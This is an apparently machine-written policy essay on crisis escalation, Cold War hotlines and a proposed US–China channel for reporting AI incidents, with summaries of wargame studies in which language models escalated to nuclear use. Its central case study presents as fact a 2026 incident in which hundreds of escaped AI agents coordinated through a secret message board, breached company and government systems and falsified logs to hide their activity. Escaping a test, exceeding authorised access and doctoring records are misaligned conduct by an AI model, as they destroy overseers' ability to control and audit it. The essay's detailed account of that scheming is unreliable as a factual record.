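*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government means to raise the intensity or scope of a conflict, inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but doesn't realise its rival will see the act as escalation, and accidental when nobody in authority intended the act.

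A government that orders AI agents to shut down a rival's power stations escalates deliberately. It could escalate inadvertently by sending an agent to spy on a military network without knowing that the network also carries nuclear orders, because the rival may fear a disarming strike. If a company's agent escapes from a test and gets into a foreign ministry's computers, any escalation starts with an accident.

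Threats can discourage deliberate escalation, and rivals can prevent some inadvertent escalation by telling each other which systems matter most to them. Accidents require better containment beforehand and a quick, believable explanation afterwards. Threats can't deter accidents, because nobody chooses to cause them, but they might push a government to supervise its companies more strictly.

### Ladders, thresholds and chance

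In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and the first real use of nuclear weapons comes after rung 20. Kahn knew that states could skip rungs or climb back down. Two rivals may also disagree about which rung they are on.

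Clear thresholds help rivals limit a conflict without talking to each other. Schelling's example was poison gas, which both sides largely kept off the battlefields of the Second World War. Each side could understand a rule of "no gas" and expect the other to understand it, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom.

Computer intrusions have no equally clear threshold. Governments spy on each other's networks all the time and don't intend to stop, so a ban on all intrusions would be simple but unrealistic. A workable threshold would depend on what the intruder does or where it goes. Stopping a hospital's computers is easy to distinguish from reading its files, and a ban on entering nuclear command systems is about as simple as "no gas". But an AI agent may cross such a threshold before anyone notices.

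Schelling's idea of brinkmanship was to use the danger of losing control as a threat. Suppose that losing a dispute would do a state 100 units of harm and a war would do it 2,000. A threat to start the war isn't believable, but the state might take a step that carries a 3 per cent chance of war, because the expected harm is only 60 units. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Its weakness is that the risks add up if the state keeps taking such steps.

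In Schelling's theory, leaders choose to take a step whose consequences they can't control. An escaped AI agent adds risk that no leader chose, and the other side may mistake the escape for deliberate pressure. A government could also try to exploit the danger by hinting that its agents might escape its control. That would be short-sighted, because nobody would then believe the government when it reported a real accident.

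### What the Cold War arrangements did

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long message proposing a settlement. The superpowers set up a hotline the following year and later added three arrangements for incidents that leaders might not have planned.

| Arrangement | What it did | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
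| Hotline (1963) | Carried written messages between the two capitals by teletype | A secure line that both governments agree to answer |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Required immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war | An agreed list of incidents that require a warning |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other, and had the two navies review incidents every year | Rules for testing and using agents, with regular technical meetings |
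| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Exchanged routine notices, such as those of missile launches, through offices staffed day and night | Permanent staff who know their counterparts and practise using the line |

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. The United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the line to tell Moscow why. Soviet officers could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American intervention in the war. President Johnson could explain the flight because he knew where his aircraft were going.

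The 1971 agreement covered unexplained incidents as well as known accidents. Each side had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems, and either could ask the other for information about such an incident. An AI agreement would need the same right to ask, since the victim of an intrusion may know about it before the government of the country it came from.

The Incidents at Sea agreement forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers could discuss a near-collision with other officers without making it a test of national prestige. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Other things had also changed, so the agreement may not have caused all of the decline.

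The United States and China have had less success. They had agreed on a phone line between their presidents by 1998. But when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

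In both cases the equipment existed, but Chinese officials were unwilling or not authorised to use it at once. China has also closed channels to show displeasure. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* reports that the two militaries stopped holding direct talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, a White House official at the time, said that Americans used unofficial meetings of experts to suggest ways of reopening the talks. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in 2023.

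Chinese officials have often suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. They could likewise object to an AI incident channel if they thought it let American companies carry on with dangerous tests and apologise afterwards. The channel would be easier to defend if every warning led to a report on what the company had changed.

### What happened when agents got out in 2026

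The Hugging Face attack, which began on 11 July, involved two American companies, so there was no danger of war. It is still the best evidence of how quickly anyone can explain such an incident. The table combines the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) with reports from The Record (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*) and Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

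| Date | What Hugging Face knew or did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detected the attack and ended it two days later | Had not linked the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Disclosed an attack by an AI agent and said it had told the police, but did not know who was responsible | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it |
| 19 July | Still didn't know who was responsible | Began investigating how its agents had gained extra access to its own systems |
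| 20 July | Told OpenAI that it had already cancelled the stolen credentials | Realised that its agents had caused the breach |
| 21 July | Said it believed OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announced publicly that its models were responsible |

American law enforcement had the victim's report by 16 July, but OpenAI couldn't have told them who was responsible until at least four days later. The two companies could then compare credentials and agree on what had happened. A Chinese ministry and an American company would have found that harder, because each might have feared giving the other information it could use in a future attack.

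The first accounts also needed correcting. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July, then corrected it on 30 July to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, had not taken part in OpenAI's deployment. Such a correction matters much more between states, because by then a government may already have accused the wrong party.

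A full account took more than six weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page report and a 91-page independent analysis appeared on 26 August. The independent analysis covered only 7 to 13 July and focused on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator therefore can't rely on any record that the agents could change.

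Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. The public learned of the American cases weeks or more after they happened, though officials may have heard privately sooner. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion, but China would have had more reason to suspect this after a similar breach.

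### The same intrusion across the Pacific

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents on a Friday evening when one of them gets into the computers of a hospital group in southern China. The company hasn't noticed, and the US government doesn't know about the test. The timings below are invented and are optimistic compared with what happened in July.

| Hours after entry | In China | In the United States |
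|---:|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital network | The test appears normal |
| 6 | Laboratory and appointment systems fail, and the hospitals call the police | Nobody has noticed |
| 18 | Investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers | An engineer sees unusual traffic and starts to investigate |
| 30 | Officials tell the leadership about an attack from America and a patient's death | The company suspects its agents, but doesn't know which systems they reached |
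| 48 | The leadership meets to choose a response | The company's lawyers discuss whether they have to tell anyone |
| 60 | China accuses the United States publicly | The company calls Washington |
| 72 | Officials prepare a cyberattack in return | Washington sends an explanation |

At the pace of the Hugging Face case, the company wouldn't have identified its agents until about hour 216. Even in this faster scenario, the explanation comes after China has publicly committed itself to an accusation. Retracting it would embarrass China's leaders, who would also have to explain why they now believed the Americans.

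At hour 18 the evidence fits an accident at an American company, an American intelligence operation, or criminals or a third country using rented servers. Jervis found that leaders tend to overestimate how centrally controlled an adversary's behaviour is, so Chinese analysts might lean towards an intelligence operation. They may also know that American AI companies work for the Pentagon.

The timing of an American explanation affects how far China should believe it. Suppose that Chinese analysts start with a 30 per cent estimate that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, there is a 40 per cent chance that the Americans will discover and report it before China complains. If it was deliberate, the chance of such an early warning is only 2 per cent, because it would give the operation away. By Bayes' rule, an early warning should lower the analysts' estimate to 2 per cent, and silence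 should raise it to 41 per cent.

If the Americans had said at hour 20 that the incident was an accident, that would have settled the matter. By hour 72, after China has complained, they will probably say so whether or not it is true, so the denial should barely change China's estimate of whether the incident was deliberate.

A better reporting system can make the accidents it misses more dangerous. If American companies reported 80 per cent of accidents before the victim complained, silence would raise the estimated probability that an incident was deliberate to 68 per cent, because an accident would usually have brought a warning. China should still ask before it retaliates, and the United States should be able to answer "we don't know yet" without seeming to confess.

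The explanation could also raise new doubts. To prove that its agent acted alone, the company might have to share the agent's instructions and logs, which could reveal how the company's models find weaknesses in computers. China might have to reveal how it traced the agent, which could help American hackers avoid detection next time. And if the agent had got into a military hospital, some Chinese officials would find an accident hard to believe whatever the logs showed.

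The roles could just as easily be reversed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models are already being used in cyberattacks. If American officials heard that a Chinese company's AI agent had entered a US hospital's computer systems by mistake, they might suspect a cover story.

### The channel agreed in September

American and Chinese officials had been discussing an emergency line for AI since Biden and Xi met in California in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to talk about export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

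The Trump administration showed little interest at first. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed American and Chinese officials. They began to explore the idea again before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States kept export controls on chips out of the talks. Excluding them made the proposal easier for Washington to offer but left out what China most wanted to discuss. Beijing didn't say at first whether it accepted.

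Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term.

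The agreement left the practical questions open. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche doubted that either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

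In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Knowing how the other side tests its models could help each government judge whether an accident is a plausible explanation for an incident.

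#### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly, hour-long meeting amid new disputes over chips. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

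No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was less specific. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could equally describe a shared hope or a rule for either country's armed forces.

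If both governments accept Bessent's version, it covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which was only about the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it leaves "involved" and "major" undefined. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not control the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure.

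The agreement also wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack or the imagined hospital case, because a company's test isn't a military action. It might reduce the danger later if it kept either side from letting an automated system choose how to retaliate.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the summit that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed to be managed carefully. An incident channel doesn't require global regulation, but it does require the American government to find out quickly what American companies' agents have done, which probably means regulating them at home.

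Relations worsened soon after the summit. On 30 November American agencies warned US firms of growing risks in China, and Beijing accused the agencies of a smear, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The United States had also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips located in other countries. The two leaders still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

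A harder test came in early December, when The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably breached American government systems using Artex, an AI tool released by a Chinese engineer. The targets included an unclassified intelligence platform used by the CIA and an FBI crime database. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* quotes Trump's response: "We spy on China, they spy on us."

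His reaction probably made escalation less likely, because he treated the breaches as ordinary spying. It also shows why an incident channel can't simply cover every intrusion. Neither government will use the channel to announce its own espionage, and each could use it to pass off a discovered spying operation as an accident.

The case also shows how far attribution can lag behind an attack. India TV's *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* cites Microsoft's finding that Artex can gain lasting, privileged access to a network in minutes. The FBI warned about the tool on 13 November, but three weeks later none of the affected agencies had publicly named a culprit. Both criminals and state-backed hackers had used Artex, so finding it on a network didn't show who was responsible.

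### What a working channel has to define

The two governments have to agree on what triggers a warning, who sends it, what deadline applies, what evidence goes with it, and what happens afterwards. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as serious physical or economic harm.

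Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings, but staff could receive so many that they missed the serious ones. Chan's would produce few messages, and some would come only after the damage. The governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging routine notices of unauthorised access and senior officials hearing at once about danger to essential services. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command systems. Governments should also report unexplained incidents, as the 1971 agreement required.

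A government will usually send the message, but a company will supply the facts. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first have to require their largest AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing American laws are poorly suited to this purpose. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Neither law requires reports to go directly to officials who can call Beijing.

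Someone at the other end needs the authority to answer without waiting for a political decision, and in 2001 no one had it. The two militaries at least have regular contacts to build on. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and presents the talks favourably. But naval officers can't explain what a company's AI agent did, so an AI channel needs its own technical staff.

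The reporting deadline should start when a company first suspects that its agents have reached an outside system. If it starts only when the company is sure, the company can delay by continuing to investigate. Suppose the victim's leaders will choose a response after 48 hours. If the company takes 24 hours to become suspicious and 12 more to tell its government, and the government takes another 6 to send a warning, the warning arrives with 6 hours to spare. If the rule allowed the company 72 hours to report, the company could comply and the warning could still arrive after the victim's leaders had chosen their response.

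Reports sent quickly will contain mistakes, so the parties should expect corrections and not treat them as proof of deceit. The first message could cover only which servers the company uses, when the activity began, what the company has shut down and what it still doesn't know.

Evidence has to come from records that the agents couldn't alter, such as logs on a separate system. A company could also announce that it will stop all its agents at a particular minute, so the victim can check whether the intrusion stops then too. If it did, that would show that the company controlled the agents, without revealing any code. To prove that nobody had ordered the attack, the company would also have to show investigators the agents' instructions, perhaps through a third party that both governments accepted.

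The victim also needs assurance that its information won't help the other side plan another intrusion. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Each government could promise to use what it received only to resolve the incident, but the other couldn't easily verify that promise, so the first exchanges should probably contain little sensitive information.

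After the emergency, the company should repair the damage and explain what it has changed, and both governments should review the case at a regular meeting. The governments should also agree to keep the line open even when they suspend other talks. China could still refuse to answer, as it did in 2023, but it would then be breaking a specific promise, and an unanswered call would be easier to interpret.

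### What crisis simulations can show

No government has yet had to manage a serious AI accident involving a nuclear-armed rival, so researchers use simulations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early set for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Each run began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and one language model played the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 turns. The model could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack.

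All five models in the study escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations out of date, so the escalation rates are weak evidence about current systems. The study is useful as history because it showed early that a model could escalate even from a peaceful start.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models' overall choices were fairly similar to the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and the results depended on the model and the instructions. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing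 the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Simulations in which everybody agrees are a serious problem for anyone using models to predict what a government will do. In a real crisis, the outcome may depend on whether an adviser objects, as several did in Kennedy's meetings about Cuba, and these simulations can't show how often such an objection would succeed.

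In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play each other as leaders of nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, and chose their actions from an escalation ladder based on Kahn's. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose to give in, though they sometimes reduced the violence. In 86 per cent of the games, an accident built into the simulation made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

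Payne also found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated much further when it faced a deadline. This suggests a danger for governments that ask models for advice in a crisis, since describing the situation as urgent could change the advice. The 95 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons in such crises, because the models had no citizens to lose and 21 games with the same rules are closer to one experiment than to 21 different crises.

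*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame with human players, set in East Asia, in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous military systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's more recent "Day After AGI" exercises, current and former officials play the president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, they have to consider how to respond to destructive cyberattacks by AI agents before they can be sure who, if anyone, is behind them.

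Officials who take part in a crisis exercise know the procedures and rivalries of real governments better than a language model does. But they also know that nobody will die, and the organisers decide what evidence they see and when, so the share who choose to retaliate is weak evidence of how often a real president would. An exercise can still reveal real gaps, for example if none of the players knows which Chinese office to call.

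The two governments could therefore learn more about the September channel from drills than from another estimate of the chance of war. They could stage a harmless intrusion without telling the duty staff in advance, then measure how long an accurate warning takes to arrive. If one arrived within 48 hours in all 20 such drills, they could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate under similar conditions was below 14 per cent. That would be a modest result after a lot of work, and a real crisis would be harder than a drill, but both governments could check the result themselves.
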